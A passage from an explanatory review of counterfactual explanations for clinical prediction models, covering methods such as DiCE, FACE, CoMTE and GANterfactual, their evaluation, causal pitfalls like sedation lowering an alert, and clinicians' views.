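Mothilal and colleagues use a hinge loss instead, which penalizes predictions only for being on the wrong side of the threshold or too close to it. When the aim is a lower risk,

penalty = max(0, 1 + log-odds of f(x′))

A risk of 52% gets a penalty of 1.08 and a risk of 46% gets 0.84. The penalty reaches zero at a risk of about 27%, and changing the patient's values further doesn't reduce it. With a squared penalty and a target of 0, the search would keep lowering the risk and make needlessly large changes.

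### What counts as a small change

As with the search for similar patients, the answer depends on how the software measures distance. Wachter's team recommend

d(x, x′) = sum over features of |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance between a patient's value and the median. Dividing by it makes a change count for less in a feature that varies widely. Suppose another model would withdraw its alert if the respiratory rate fell from 28 to 22 breaths per minute, or if the lactate fell from 4 to 2.5 mmol/L. The lactate change is smaller in raw units (1.5 against 6), but if the MADs are 3 breaths per minute and 0.5 mmol/L, the respiratory rate change is smaller after dividing (2 against 3).

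The formula fails for a yes/no feature when more than half the patients share one value, because it divides by the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is then zero. Mothilal's team instead count any change in a categorical feature as a distance of 1.

Minimising the sum of absolute changes also favours sparse answers, in which few features change. Suppose a risk must fall by 6 points, and each unit of change lowers it by 3 points in feature A and by 2 points in feature B. Minimising the sum of absolute changes gives a change of 2 units in A and none in B. Minimising the sum of squared changes gives about 1.4 units in A and 0.9 in B, so a clinician would have to consider two changes instead of one.

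Wachter and colleagues show how much the measure matters with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades. For one student with a below-average prediction, they asked what would have made it average:

| Distance measure | College grade average | Entrance exam score |
|---|---|---|
| (Student's real values) | 2.7 | 18.3 |
| Squared changes, unscaled | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared changes, scaled by standard deviation | 2.9 | 34.1 |
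| Absolute changes, scaled by MAD | 2.7 | 34.9 |

The unscaled measure counts one grade point the same as one exam point, so it produces a counterfactual with an impossible grade average. The counterfactual from the last measure changes only the exam score. All three counterfactuals are for the same model and student.

### Fixed features and impossible patients

In the same experiment, race was coded as 0 or 1, but the search returned meaningless values such as 0.3 and −1.0. The researchers fixed this by running the search twice, with race held at 0 and then at 1, and keeping the closer answer. Every counterfactual they list for a black student then changed the student's race to white, which showed that the model's predictions depended on race.

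Putting race on a list of unchangeable features would have hidden that dependence, so the list should suit the purpose of the explanation. Someone auditing a model for bias should let every feature vary, while a doctor looking for something to treat cannot use a counterfactual that changes the patient's age or sex. *Enhancing Framingham Cardiovascular Risk Score Transparency through Logic-Based XAI* (2026) makes this distinction for a score that predicts heart disease. Systolic blood pressure and total cholesterol, both treatable, each appeared in more than 40% of the paper's counterfactuals.

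Software can also limit each feature to a range, as Wachter's team did when they confined a diabetes model's inputs to values seen in the training data. Such limits apply to one feature at a time, so they can't rule out an impossible combination. Mothilal and colleagues give the example of advising someone to earn a higher degree and become younger.

On the ward where a high lactate and a high respiratory rate always occur together, a patient with a high lactate and normal breathing is equally unrealistic. The nearest realistic counterfactual makes both features normal and has a risk of 40. It needs two changes instead of one, but data from real patients support the prediction. Methods can build a preference for realistic counterfactuals into the search. For example, *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) penalizes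 implausibility as well as distance and the number of changes.

### Several counterfactuals at once

Different clinicians may be able to act on different features, so a set of counterfactuals can be more useful than the single nearest one. DiCE (diverse counterfactual explanations), the method of Mothilal's team, looks for k of them together by minimizing

average hinge loss + λ₁ × average distance from the patient − λ₂ × diversity

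They set λ₁ to 0.5 and λ₂ to 1. Diversity is the determinant of a matrix whose entries are 1 / (1 + distance between two counterfactuals). For a pair, this equals 1 − 1 / (1 + distance)². If distance is the number of features that differ, two identical counterfactuals score 0, two that differ in one feature score 0.75, and two that differ in three score 0.94.

DiCE starts from random values and improves them by gradient descent for up to 5,000 steps. To keep the number of changed features small, it then restores the original values of continuous features that changed only slightly, stopping before the prediction would switch back.

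In tests on data about income, credit and bail, nearly all of DiCE's counterfactuals changed the prediction, even when the researchers asked for ten. They were more varied than those from competing methods, but further from the original person. Hospital data may be harder for DiCE. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) ran it in five settings on each of four datasets. The average share of valid counterfactuals never fell below 96% on the three financial datasets, but ranged from 68% to 99% on hospital triage data.

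Sometimes there are few counterfactuals, and they are too similar to be real alternatives. With age fixed, the invented patient has only two, a normal respiratory rate with or without a normal lactate, and both require the same change in breathing.

### Paths through real patients

FACE (feasible and actionable counterfactual explanations) uses only people in the dataset as counterfactuals. Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019), in *FACE*, argue that the nearest point across the threshold often lies where there are few data, and that models tend to be less reliable there. They also want a chain of similar cases to connect the patient to the counterfactual:

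1. Treat each past patient as a point, and link pairs whose data are similar.
2. Give each link a length, which is the distance between the two patients multiplied by a factor that grows as data become scarcer around the midpoint.
3. Delete links that require an impossible change, such as a change of sex or a fall in age.
4. Keep as candidates the patients whose prediction is safely past the threshold and who have enough similar patients around them.
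5. Find the candidate with the shortest path from the current patient.

In the experiments, the factor is −log(density). A direct link with a distance of 2 through a region of density 0.1 has a length of 4.6. A detour of two links, each with a distance of 1.5 through a region of density 0.5, has a total length of 2.1, so FACE selects the detour.

The thresholds in step 4 can change which counterfactual is found. If the hospital wanted a counterfactual risk of 40 or less, to stay safely below the alert threshold, the invented patient would need a normal lactate as well as a normal respiratory rate. Strict settings may leave no candidates. In tests on artificial data, Poyiadzi and colleagues started with settings under which FACE found no counterfactual, then relaxed them until it found one. Relaxing them too far produced poor counterfactuals. Their only other test used FACE to turn images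 of handwritten zeros into eights, so they provide no evidence about patients. FACE also has the same privacy problem as sample importance, because its counterfactual is a real patient's record.

### Replacing a whole time series

Monitoring a patient produces long series of measurements, such as heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen level. Changing single readings would produce traces that no monitor would record. *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning on Multivariate Time Series Data* (Ates, Aksar and colleagues, 2020) presents CoMTE, a method that replaces entire series instead. It was designed to explain the predictions of models that analyse monitoring data from supercomputers. Applied to patients, it would produce statements such as "with this other patient's heart-rate trace, there would have been no alert".

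The software picks several donors, who are the most similar training cases that the model correctly placed in the desired class. For each donor, it looks for the set of series to swap that minimizes

(max(0, τ − p))² + λ × max(0, number of series swapped − 3)

where p is the model's probability for the desired class and τ is the probability to aim for. The first three swaps are free because the researchers consider three features a suitable number for an explanation. Finding the best set is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast for every large case. A greedy version therefore swaps whichever series raises p most, then the next, until p reaches τ.

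Suppose the donor is a patient over 75 with normal lactate and normal breathing throughout. Swapping the lactate series would bring the invented patient's risk to 52%, and swapping the respiratory series would bring it to 46%, so the software would choose the respiratory series. Ates and colleagues set τ at 0.95, which here would mean a risk of 5% or less. No row in the table has a risk that low, so the hospital would have to choose a lower τ. A solution always exists if the donor's own prediction reaches τ, because swapping every series makes the patient's data identical to the donor's.

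Although each series in the result is real, combining one patient's heart rate with another's blood pressure, for example, could produce a pair that would not occur in any single patient. *UniCoMTE* (2025) adapts the method to electrocardiograms and evaluates the results with a questionnaire for practising clinicians. *What-If Explanations Over Time* (2026) reviews other methods that use short, characteristic stretches of a signal instead of whole series.

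These explanations may also be unstable. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent*, Chukwu, Schouten and colleagues (2025) added random noise to the inputs of several leading methods, and the counterfactuals changed markedly. Bedside measurements always contain some noise, so two readings taken a minute apart could lead to different explanations.

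### Counterfactual images

The optimization described above works badly on images such as X-rays, because tiny changes scattered across the pixels can alter a network's prediction without altering anything a person can see. Generative methods instead train a second network to redraw the image.

*GANterfactual* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2022) generates counterfactual images for a network that detects pneumonia from chest X-rays. It builds on CycleGAN, an existing method for translating images from one class to another. One generator is trained to turn healthy lungs into lungs with pneumonia, and a second to do the reverse. Two other networks, called discriminators, are trained to distinguish generated images from real ones, which pushes the generators to produce realistic X-rays. Translating an image to the other class and back must also restore the original, which discourages changes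 to unrelated features such as the patient's ribs and heart.

CycleGAN on its own learns the difference between the two classes of X-ray, which may not be what the pneumonia detector relies on. The researchers therefore added a penalty for any generated picture that the detector doesn't place in the opposite class:

total loss = realism + 10 × (error after translating there and back) + (change to images already in the target class) + (detector's distance from the opposite prediction)

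They trained the system on 10,403 X-rays and tested it on 2,972. Its pictures changed the detector's prediction in 94.68% of cases, compared with 37.75% for plain CycleGAN. The prediction changed for 99.77% of the X-rays labelled normal but only 87.19% of those labelled as having the cloudy areas typical of pneumonia.

Mertes's team then tested the explanations on 118 people recruited online, only eight of whom had health care experience. Each person saw 12 X-rays, half of which the detector had classified wrongly, and predicted how the detector had classified each one. A slider blended the X-ray into one of three explanations, depending on the person's group: the counterfactual picture, a LIME map, or a map made by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the prediction back through the network to the pixels. Afterwards, the participants described what they thought the detector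 based its classifications on.

This table gives the counterfactual group's advantage as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation:

| Measure | Advantage over LIME | Advantage over LRP |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the detector's answer | 1.55 | 1.47 |
| Describing what it looks for | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Trust in the detector | Not significant | 0.58 |

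A d of 1.5 is very large. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the counterfactual group did better than about 93% of the comparison group. The counterfactual group was also more confident, but only about the answers they got right. The LIME group understood the detector less well than the counterfactual group but trusted it about as much, which the researchers thought might mean that the LIME group's trust was unjustified.

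However, the prediction task may have favoured counterfactuals. If the slider clears a cloudy lung, the detector must have classified the original image as pneumonia, so participants could infer the answer from the direction of the change. The written descriptions are a fairer test, and the advantage of counterfactuals there was about half as large. Participants who saw heat maps often named the spine or the abdomen, while those who saw counterfactuals more often mentioned the cloudiness that the detector had learned to find.

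These pictures might be less useful to a radiologist. The researchers trained the generators to make the detector give the opposite answer with high confidence, so the pictures change more than is needed to cross the threshold. They chose this for laypeople and say experts may find the changes exaggerated. A generator may also add typical signs of pneumonia that the detector does not use, because the discriminators reward realism. The researchers expect the method to work best when a diagnosis depends on texture, as pneumonia does, and had not yet tried it on other kinds of image.

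### Measuring the quality of a counterfactual

Researchers usually compare methods on four measures:

- **Validity** is the share of the returned counterfactuals that really change the prediction. Mothilal's team count duplicates only once.
- **Proximity** is how close the counterfactuals are to the real patient.
- **Sparsity** is how few features change. Some papers report the number changed, so that lower is better, and others the share left alone, so that higher is better.
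- **Plausibility** is whether the changed data could belong to a real patient. (This is not the same as an explanation looking plausible to a clinician.)

For the invented patient, "normal respiratory rate" is valid and changes one feature of three. "Normal lactate" is just as sparse but invalid.

Isa, Boukari and Aliyu (2026), in *FCA-Guided Counterfactual Explanations for Multi-Modal Breast Cancer Diagnosis*, report such scores for a new method that limits its search to combinations of features found in real patients. They compared it with their own versions of four older methods on 60 cases:

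| Method | Validity | Features changed | Proximity (1 = identical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 1.000 | 2.37 | 0.900 |
| NICE | 1.000 | 11.87 | 0.900 |
| FACE | 1.000 | 55.68 | 0.781 |
| Wachter | 0.983 | 61.62 | – |
| DiCE | 0.333 | – | 0.917 |

NICE copies features one by one from the nearest patient in the other class until the prediction changes. The version of FACE in this comparison returns that nearest patient without looking for a path. Two-thirds of DiCE's attempts failed to change the prediction, and failed attempts tend to stay close to the original patient. This gives DiCE the best proximity in the comparison, so proximity means little without validity.

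The new method achieves perfect validity partly because its software switches to NICE's procedure if its own search fails. It makes few changes mainly because a final step restores every feature it can to its original value without losing the new prediction. Without that step, the average number of changes rises to 5.05.

The data raise further doubts. The researchers labelled patients high-risk if they had advanced-stage cancer, affected lymph nodes, metastases or a "triple negative" tumour, and then gave the model these same facts as inputs. A counterfactual that flips the prediction could therefore just restate the definition of the label. The listed inputs even include whether the patient had died. The paper also gives two different numbers of patients (312 and 500) and of features (180 and 62).

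None of these scores measures whether a patient with the changed features is medically possible. Isa and colleagues rate their method's plausibility as "Moderate" but don't measure it. Some of the features are numerical summaries of tissue images, so even a counterfactual that changes only two features could be meaningless to an oncologist. Isa and colleagues leave a study with clinicians to future work.

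Mothilal's team tried to estimate how useful counterfactuals are without recruiting participants. They trained a very simple classifier on the patient and a handful of counterfactuals, to imitate a person guessing how the model treats similar cases. Its predictions matched the model's about as well as LIME's did, although LIME used 5,000 samples. But the classifier extrapolates consistently from every example, and a doctor may not. The researchers say that such measures can't replace experiments with people.

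## Would the change named by a counterfactual help the patient?

The nearest counterfactual for the invented patient has a normal respiratory rate and a predicted risk of 46. A doctor could get that result within minutes by giving a sedative that slows the patient's breathing. The alert would stop, but the illness would remain. Sedation could also do harm, because a patient with high lactate often has too much acid in the blood, and fast breathing helps correct this by clearing carbon dioxide.

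A counterfactual describes a change to the model's input, and quite different events could produce the same change. Suppose the patient has an infection, which the model has no feature for:

```
            ┌─> high lactate ───┐
infection ──┼─> fast breathing ─┴─> predicted risk
            └─> deterioration
```

Each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. The infection raises both the lactate and the respiratory rate, and it may also make the patient deteriorate. The model sees only the two signs and the patient's age. The recorded respiratory rate could become normal in at least three ways:

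| Event | Respiratory rate | Lactate | Predicted risk (%) | Effect on the patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse corrects a wrong measurement | Normal | High | 46 | None |
| A sedative slows the breathing | Normal | High | 46 | Still infected, and breathing less |
| Antibiotics cure the infection | Normal | Normal | 40 | Better |

The 46 is the percentage of past patients over 75 with high lactate and normal breathing who deteriorated. It is a fair estimate of the patient's risk if the nurse miscounted the breaths, because the patient then belongs to that group. It is misleading for the sedated patient, because the patients in that group were breathing normally without a drug. The search for the smallest change also ranks the cure below the sedative, because the cure changes two features and the sedative only one.

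### How asthma came to look protective

The risks in a model's training data also depend on the care past patients received. The best-known example is the pneumonia model that gave asthma patients a lower risk. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large project in the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate method. On one dataset, they gave a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression.

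Another method in the project learned readable rules, and one of them exposed the asthma pattern. Pneumonia patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, and this aggressive care worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Caruana (2017) adds in his talk slides, *Transparent ML*, that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

Acting on an accurate prediction can be dangerous, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 10% of pneumonia patients without asthma die. Of those with asthma, 15% would die with ordinary care but only 6% die with intensive care, which nearly all of them get. The records show a risk of about 6% for asthma patients, and a model that predicts 6% is accurate as long as hospitals keep treating them this way. If a hospital used the prediction to send asthma patients home, their risk would rise to 15% or more.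 For a high-risk patient without asthma, the nearest counterfactual might even be the same patient with asthma.

The developers knew several ways to repair the networks, such as retraining them without the asthma patients. They still chose logistic regression for use on patients, because they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. For instance, pregnant women might also receive aggressive care and so appear to be at low risk. The logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the developers could correct it by changing one weight.

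Two decades later, Caruana's team trained a newer kind of readable model on records of 14,199 pneumonia patients from the project. The model learned the asthma pattern again, and also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected the same cause but had not confirmed it. Caruana (2022) says in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the model is good for a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

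### When one change causes another

A treatment that alters one feature usually alters others as well. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, build these side effects into the search. They begin with a bank that grants a loan if

salary + 5 × savings ≥ $225,000

An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 scores $200,000. An ordinary counterfactual would tell her to raise her salary to $100,000 or her savings to $30,000. But suppose that people in her position save 30% of their salary, so that salary has an arrow to savings in the causal graph. The effect of a pay rise then takes three steps to calculate:

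1. Find the part of her savings that her salary doesn't explain: 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = $2,500.
2. Set her salary to the new value, say $85,000.
3. Recalculate her savings: 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = $28,000.

Her score is now 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = $225,000, so a rise of $10,000 is enough. In general, a feature that nobody acts on directly changes only through its causes:

new value = old value + f(new values of its causes) − f(old values of its causes)

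Here f is the equation linking the feature to its causes. The method then searches for the set of actions that changes the prediction with the least effort, instead of the nearest feature values that change it. Karimi and his co-authors prove that this set never takes more effort than acting directly on a counterfactual.

A counterfactual can also fail because changing one feature changes others. In another of their examples, a model that predicts rice yields recommends a field at a higher altitude. Higher fields are colder, so the predicted yield may not improve. They prove that, in general, changing just the features named in a counterfactual is certain to produce the promised result only if those features don't affect any others.

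They also tested their method on 50 people whom a model had classed as risky borrowers. Acting on ordinary counterfactuals required more change than following their method, on average 39% more when the model was a logistic regression and 65% more when it was a decision tree. These figures depend on a causal graph that the researchers assumed and on how they measured total change, which was to divide the change in each feature by that feature's range and add the results.

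Karimi and colleagues make two distinctions that apply well to medicine. The first is between features that can change and features that someone can change directly. Lactate can change, but doctors lower it by treating its cause. The second is between actions that replace the body's own processes and actions that add to them. Giving insulin to a patient with diabetes is an addition, because the doctor can't switch off the mechanisms that already regulate insulin levels.

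However, their method wouldn't rule out the sedative. In the infection graph, breathing has no arrow to lactate or age, so slowing it leaves them unchanged and is certain to change the prediction as the counterfactual describes. It is also the smallest change that cancels the alert, so someone would have to forbid sedation explicitly. Changing the bank model's answer helps the loan applicant because that answer decides whether she gets the money, but lowering the prediction helps the patient only if the real risk of deterioration falls with it. A causal graph for treatment therefore has to include the outcome as well as the model's features.

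Such a graph is hard to get. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, notes that learning one from data usually requires assuming that no unrecorded factor affects several features at once, which can be unrealistic. The infection is such a factor. Software given only measurements of lactate and breathing, which rise and fall together, might conclude that fast breathing raises lactate. It would then predict that the sedative lowers the risk to 40, when the model would return 46.

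### Three assumptions readers make

Even a person who can safely make the recommended change may find that it doesn't work, because the model behaves erratically near the counterfactual. Günther and colleagues, in their paper on explanation cards, list three things that a reader tends to assume about a counterfactual:

- **Monotonicity.** Going further in the same direction also works.
- **Stability of the counterfactual.** It still works if other features change a little in the meantime.
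- **Stability around the input.** Similar people would get the same result from the same change.

They show all three failing for a random forest, a model made of many decision trees. The trees' sharp thresholds can make the boundary between the two predictions jagged and leave small isolated pockets. Here is an invented example of such a model, for a patient with a respiratory rate of 28 and a lactate of 4.0 mmol/L:

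| Respiratory rate | Lactate 3.8 | Lactate 4.0 | Lactate 4.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Alert | Alert | Alert |
| **28** | Alert | **Alert (patient)** | Alert |
| 26 | Alert | Alert | Alert |
| 24 | Alert | Alert | Alert |
| 22 | Alert | No alert | Alert |
| 20 | Alert | Alert | Alert |
| 18 | No alert | No alert | No alert |

The nearest counterfactual is a respiratory rate of 22. If the patient improves further, to 20, the alert returns, so monotonicity fails. If the rate reaches 22 but the lactate has drifted to 4.2, the alert stays on, so the counterfactual isn't stable. A similar patient who starts at 30 and also slows by 6 breaths per minute reaches 24, where the alert still fires, so the advice doesn't carry over to similar patients. The statement "With a respiratory rate of 22, there would have been no alert" is still true of the model, but the doctor can't tell from it that the alert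 would return at 20.

Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual with neither kind of stability is uninformative in the sense they used for feature-importance scores, meaning that one can't reliably infer from it how the model behaves elsewhere. Either kind of stability makes it informative, but the stable region may be too small to be useful, so an explanation card would state the region's size.

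Monotonicity is a poor assumption for many vital signs, even when the model is sound. In the pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues, the risk is high for heart rates of 125 to 200 and for those of 10 to 30. A good model should trigger the alarm again if a patient's breathing becomes too slow, so a clinician needs a target range with both a lower and an upper limit.

The model may also change before the patient reaches the target. *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mishra, Dutta and colleagues, 2023) discusses borrowers who follow a counterfactual and then find that the bank has retrained its model. The same could happen to a patient who spends a year losing weight. Some methods look for counterfactuals that would remain valid under any change to the model's parameters within set limits, but these counterfactuals require a somewhat larger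 change from the patient. The survey also describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model to give very different counterfactuals to two nearly identical people, which could hide unfair treatment of one group.

### Counterfactuals with no real patients behind them

The pocket at 22 breaths per minute has another problem if no past patient was in it. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a real training case that the model classified correctly, and the prediction stays the same all along that path. Suppose every past patient without an alert had a respiratory rate of 18 or less. Any path from the pocket to those patients passes through values that set off the alert, so the counterfactual at 22 is unjustified. The one at 18 is justified, but it is further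 from the patient's actual rate, so an ordinary search would not choose it.

Laugel and colleagues test for this around a given patient as follows:

1. Find the nearest training case that the model correctly places in the other class, and draw a sphere around the patient that just reaches it.
2. Generate many random points inside the sphere and keep those that get the other prediction.
3. Link points that lie close together, which sorts them into clusters.
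4. Check whether each cluster connects to a real case, and widen the search for any that don't.

The points in clusters that never connect are unjustified, and their share of all the points from step 2 measures the risk of getting an unjustified counterfactual. As an illustration, the researchers trained a forest of three trees on artificial data with two features. It classified 98% of new cases correctly but still had an isolated pocket next to one of the cases they examined. High accuracy doesn't rule out such pockets, because accuracy is measured only where there are data. The researchers report that the risk was high on several datasets and that most existing search methods don't distinguish justified counterfactuals from unjustified ones. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) attributes such failures to models that fit their training data too closely or generalize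 too far beyond them.

Laugel's team write that an explanation with no medical cases behind it would be "conceptually useless, if not very dangerous" to a physician. This seems right for a doctor who wants to learn from the counterfactual, but a pocket is still worth finding for someone checking the model for faults. The test also needs the training data, which a vendor may not share. Passing the test doesn't make a counterfactual good advice. The original counterfactual for the invented patient, with a risk of 46, could have many real patients behind it, and sedation would still be the wrong treatment.

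### Turning counterfactuals into diabetes advice

*A novel method to derive personalized minimum viable recommendations* (Lenatti, Carlevaro and colleagues, 2022) went further than most by using counterfactuals to set health targets. The study used Canadian primary-care records of 2,791 people who later developed type 2 diabetes and 2,791 who didn't. Each record had ten features: age, sex, whether the person had hypertension, and seven measurements such as body mass index (BMI) and fasting blood sugar. For those who developed diabetes, the measurements came from one to six years before the diagnosis.

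The researchers' model draws one boundary around the high-risk people and another around the low-risk people, and leaves some of those in between unclassified. A counterfactual just inside the low-risk boundary would leave a patient barely safe, so they shrank the low-risk region until it contained few people who later developed diabetes. About one in six people in the smaller region still developed diabetes, compared with half of the whole dataset. The software then generated 10,000 points inside the smaller region and searched them for the nearest target for each high-risk patient, keeping age and sex fixed. It found a target for 882 of 1,361 patients.

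The table shows the median change that the targets required:

| Group | Fasting sugar (mmol/L) | Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | BMI | HDL cholesterol (mmol/L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women with hypertension | −1.25 | −4.9 | −5.3 | +0.41 |
| Women without hypertension | −0.50 | −1.2 | +0.1 | +0.22 |
| Men with hypertension | −1.31 | −7.5 | −2.2 | +0.68 |
| Men without hypertension | −0.80 | −2.4 | −2.0 | +0.76 |

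Most of these medians agree with ordinary medical advice, such as raising HDL, the "good" cholesterol. But the individual targets vary widely, and some contradict that advice. Among women without hypertension, at least a quarter had a target BMI 3 or more points above their own, and at least a quarter had a target HDL 0.34 or more below their own, because the nearest low-risk point lay in that direction. Some of the changes are also large. For a woman 1.65 metres tall, lowering her BMI by 5.3 means losing about 14 kilograms.

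The researchers asked seven clinicians to judge some of the targets. All seven agreed with those for a 63-year-old woman, which would lower her fasting sugar from 6.2 to 4.5 and her BMI from 28.7 to 25. They would also lower her HDL from 1.1 to 0.8, although the paper gives more than 1.3 as the optimal level for women. A change just large enough to change a model's prediction may also be too small to matter medically. For a severely obese man, the software proposed lowering his BMI from 44.1 to 40. Three clinicians disagreed, and the group was sceptical that such a small loss would reduce his risk.

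This survey is weak evidence that the advice would work. The clinicians judged whether the targets looked reasonable, and they had trouble judging risk from the same ten features. Four of the seven rated an 84-year-old woman as at only minor risk, but she developed diabetes within a year.

No patient in Lenatti and colleagues' study followed a recommendation. The researchers compared people who already had different measurements, and they say future work should examine causal relationships. Someone might lower blood sugar by losing weight or taking a drug, and the two could affect diabetes risk differently even if they produced the same reading. The targets also list BMI and blood sugar as separate changes, whereas a causal method would account for the fact that losing weight often lowers blood sugar.

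Before the targets could count as treatment advice, researchers would need to randomly assign high-risk patients to the personalized targets or the usual advice and compare how many in each group develop diabetes. They could not use the model's risk score as the outcome, because the targets are designed to lower it. If 10% of patients on the usual advice developed diabetes during the trial and the targets cut that to 8%, the trial would need about 3,200 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An easier first step would be to check in later records whether patients who reached their targets developed diabetes less often, though those patients might also differ in other ways.

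### Counterfactuals written by language models

A clinician can also ask a language model what would have to be different for it to give another answer. The model writes its reply without searching for a change that would alter its answer, so the reply may be wrong even about the model's own behaviour. *Beyond Accuracy* tested this in six language models with 150 questions from a US medical licensing exam dataset. After answering each question, the model had to make the smallest realistic change to the case that would make a specified different answer correct, then answer the rewritten question. The change counted as valid if it was small and plausible and the model chose the specified answer.

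In one question, the correct dose of heparin, a blood thinner, for a 50 kg patient was 60 × 50 × 0.5 = 1,500 units. To make 3,000 units correct, a model changed the weight to 100 kg, which is valid because doubling the weight doubles the dose. For a young man with an inflamed bowel, another model changed only the patient's sex, and its answer stayed the same.

Only 228 of the 900 attempts were valid, or 25%. In 57% of the failures the answer didn't move to the new option, and in 26% the model changed too much of the case. Another 15% were circular, meaning that the model restated the new answer without changing the clinical facts. Models that answered the original questions well could still be poor at this:

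| Model | Correct answers (%) | Valid counterfactuals (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 87.1 | 63.3 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 82.9 | 25.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 81.6 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 79.4 | 24.7 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 71.9 | 10.7 |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 55.0 | 18.0 |

The test was probably harder than a clinician's question would be. The required answer was the first option that differed from the model's own, and for some questions no small change could make that option correct. Language models judged whether each change was plausible, and no clinician checked their judgments. GPT-4o mini made 837 of the 900 judgments, including some of its own work. None of the six models tested was among the strongest available in 2026, so the test doesn't show how well the strongest models would do.

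In a second part of the test, the researchers added a sentence giving the patient's race and sex to the start of each question, which should usually make no difference to the answer. The answer changed in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons (20%). The models' settings allowed some randomness, so a few answers might have changed even without the extra sentence. The added sentence also gave the patient's age as 45 by default, which sometimes contradicted the case. One question began with a 45-year-old white man and went on to describe a 25-year-old woman.

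## What does each kind of explanation tell a clinician, and which do clinicians prefer?

A counterfactual might show that a model would predict a lower risk if a patient's respiratory rate were lower. That can be true of the model, but a doctor who sedates the patient because of it has mistaken it for advice on treatment. Readers can make a similar mistake with the other kinds of explanation. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) treats each kind as the answer to a single question. This table puts those questions in clinical terms. It lists similar and influential past patients separately because they are often different people.

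| Explanation | Question it answers | Question readers often take it to answer | Task it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | Which of this patient's data moved the prediction away from the reference? | Which of these should I treat? | Choosing what to recheck after a surprising alert |
| Similar past patients | Whom does the model treat as like this patient? | What will happen to this patient? | Judging whether the model has seen such patients |
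| Influential past patients | Whose records changed this prediction most? | Who is most like this patient? | Finding faulty training records |
| Counterfactual | What is the smallest change in the data that would change the prediction? | What would make the patient better? | Seeing how close the case is to the threshold |

### Using the explanations at the bedside

Suppose the alert for the invented patient surprises the doctor, who suspects a wrong measurement. The doctor could recheck every value if the model used three features, but with 50 would need a ranking to decide which to check first. Feature importance provides that ranking. The scores don't show whether correcting an error would change the prediction, so a doctor who finds one still has to run the model again with the corrected value.

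The doctor may instead doubt that the model was trained on any patients like this one. Twelve past patients share this patient's three features, so there is some relevant data, but not much. Seven of the 12 deteriorated, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 32% to 81%, so the true risk could easily be below the 50% alert threshold.

Those patients' outcomes can mislead a doctor who reads them as a forecast. If the software displays only three of the 12, picked at random, there is about a 16% chance that all three deteriorated, in which case the doctor may think the risk is much higher than 58%. As in the asthma case, the outcomes also depend on the care those patients received.

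A counterfactual expresses the distance to the alert threshold in clinical terms. The predicted risk shows that the invented patient is 8 points above the threshold, and the counterfactual shows that a normal respiratory rate alone would cancel the alert. A second patient, aged 75 or under with high lactate and a high respiratory rate, has a risk of 52, and a normal value for either measurement would cancel the alert. The second alert is more fragile because an error in either measurement could have caused it.

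### Explanations in deployed systems

Other professionals used these explanations before clinicians did. Bhatt and colleagues interviewed roughly 50 people at about 30 organizations, most of them outside health care. About 20 of the interviewees were data scientists who did not yet use explanations, and the other 30 described how their organizations used them. The study found that the users were overwhelmingly engineers and data scientists, who used explanations to check models before release. The people who received or acted on the predictions rarely saw an explanation.

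Feature importance was by far the most popular kind of explanation, usually as Shapley values. One company that worked with lenders turned the scores into statements such as "55% of the decision was decided by your age". The same formula would attribute 46% of the invented patient's prediction to age (22 of the 48 points), but a reader would not learn that this percentage depends on the reference patient.

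More than half of the organizations favoured influence functions for finding influential training cases, but only one had deployed them. That organization worked in insurance and wanted to show drivers how it had priced insurance for similar drivers. The calculation was too slow, and many of the cases it found were outliers that affected everyone's predictions, rather than the similar drivers the organization needed.

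In the only health care example in the paper's list of deployments, an organization wanted to flag Medicare applications with errors and use counterfactuals to explain how to correct them. Medicare is the US public health insurance programme that mainly covers older people. Counterfactuals suit this task better than they suit treatment, because correcting the data fully solves the problem.

Some organizations had experts review explanations before showing them to users, because the explanations often conflicted with the experts' beliefs. Such a review could have removed the faithful but implausible explanation in the asthma case. Bhatt and colleagues also mention privacy, slow computation and the difficulty of finding realistic counterfactuals. One researcher said managers had strongly promoted explainability, but that it had at times become a formality. These interviews took place before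 2020, so they describe early practice, not what hospitals do now.

### What clinicians say in interviews

Clinicians usually put feature importance first when researchers ask them directly. Tonekaboni and colleagues interviewed ten clinicians in Toronto, who repeatedly called it crucial to know which features led to a prediction. The clinicians wanted the features ranked both for the whole patient population and for the individual patient. A junior doctor said that a number alone is still usable, but would carry less weight in a decision than one whose meaning was clear.

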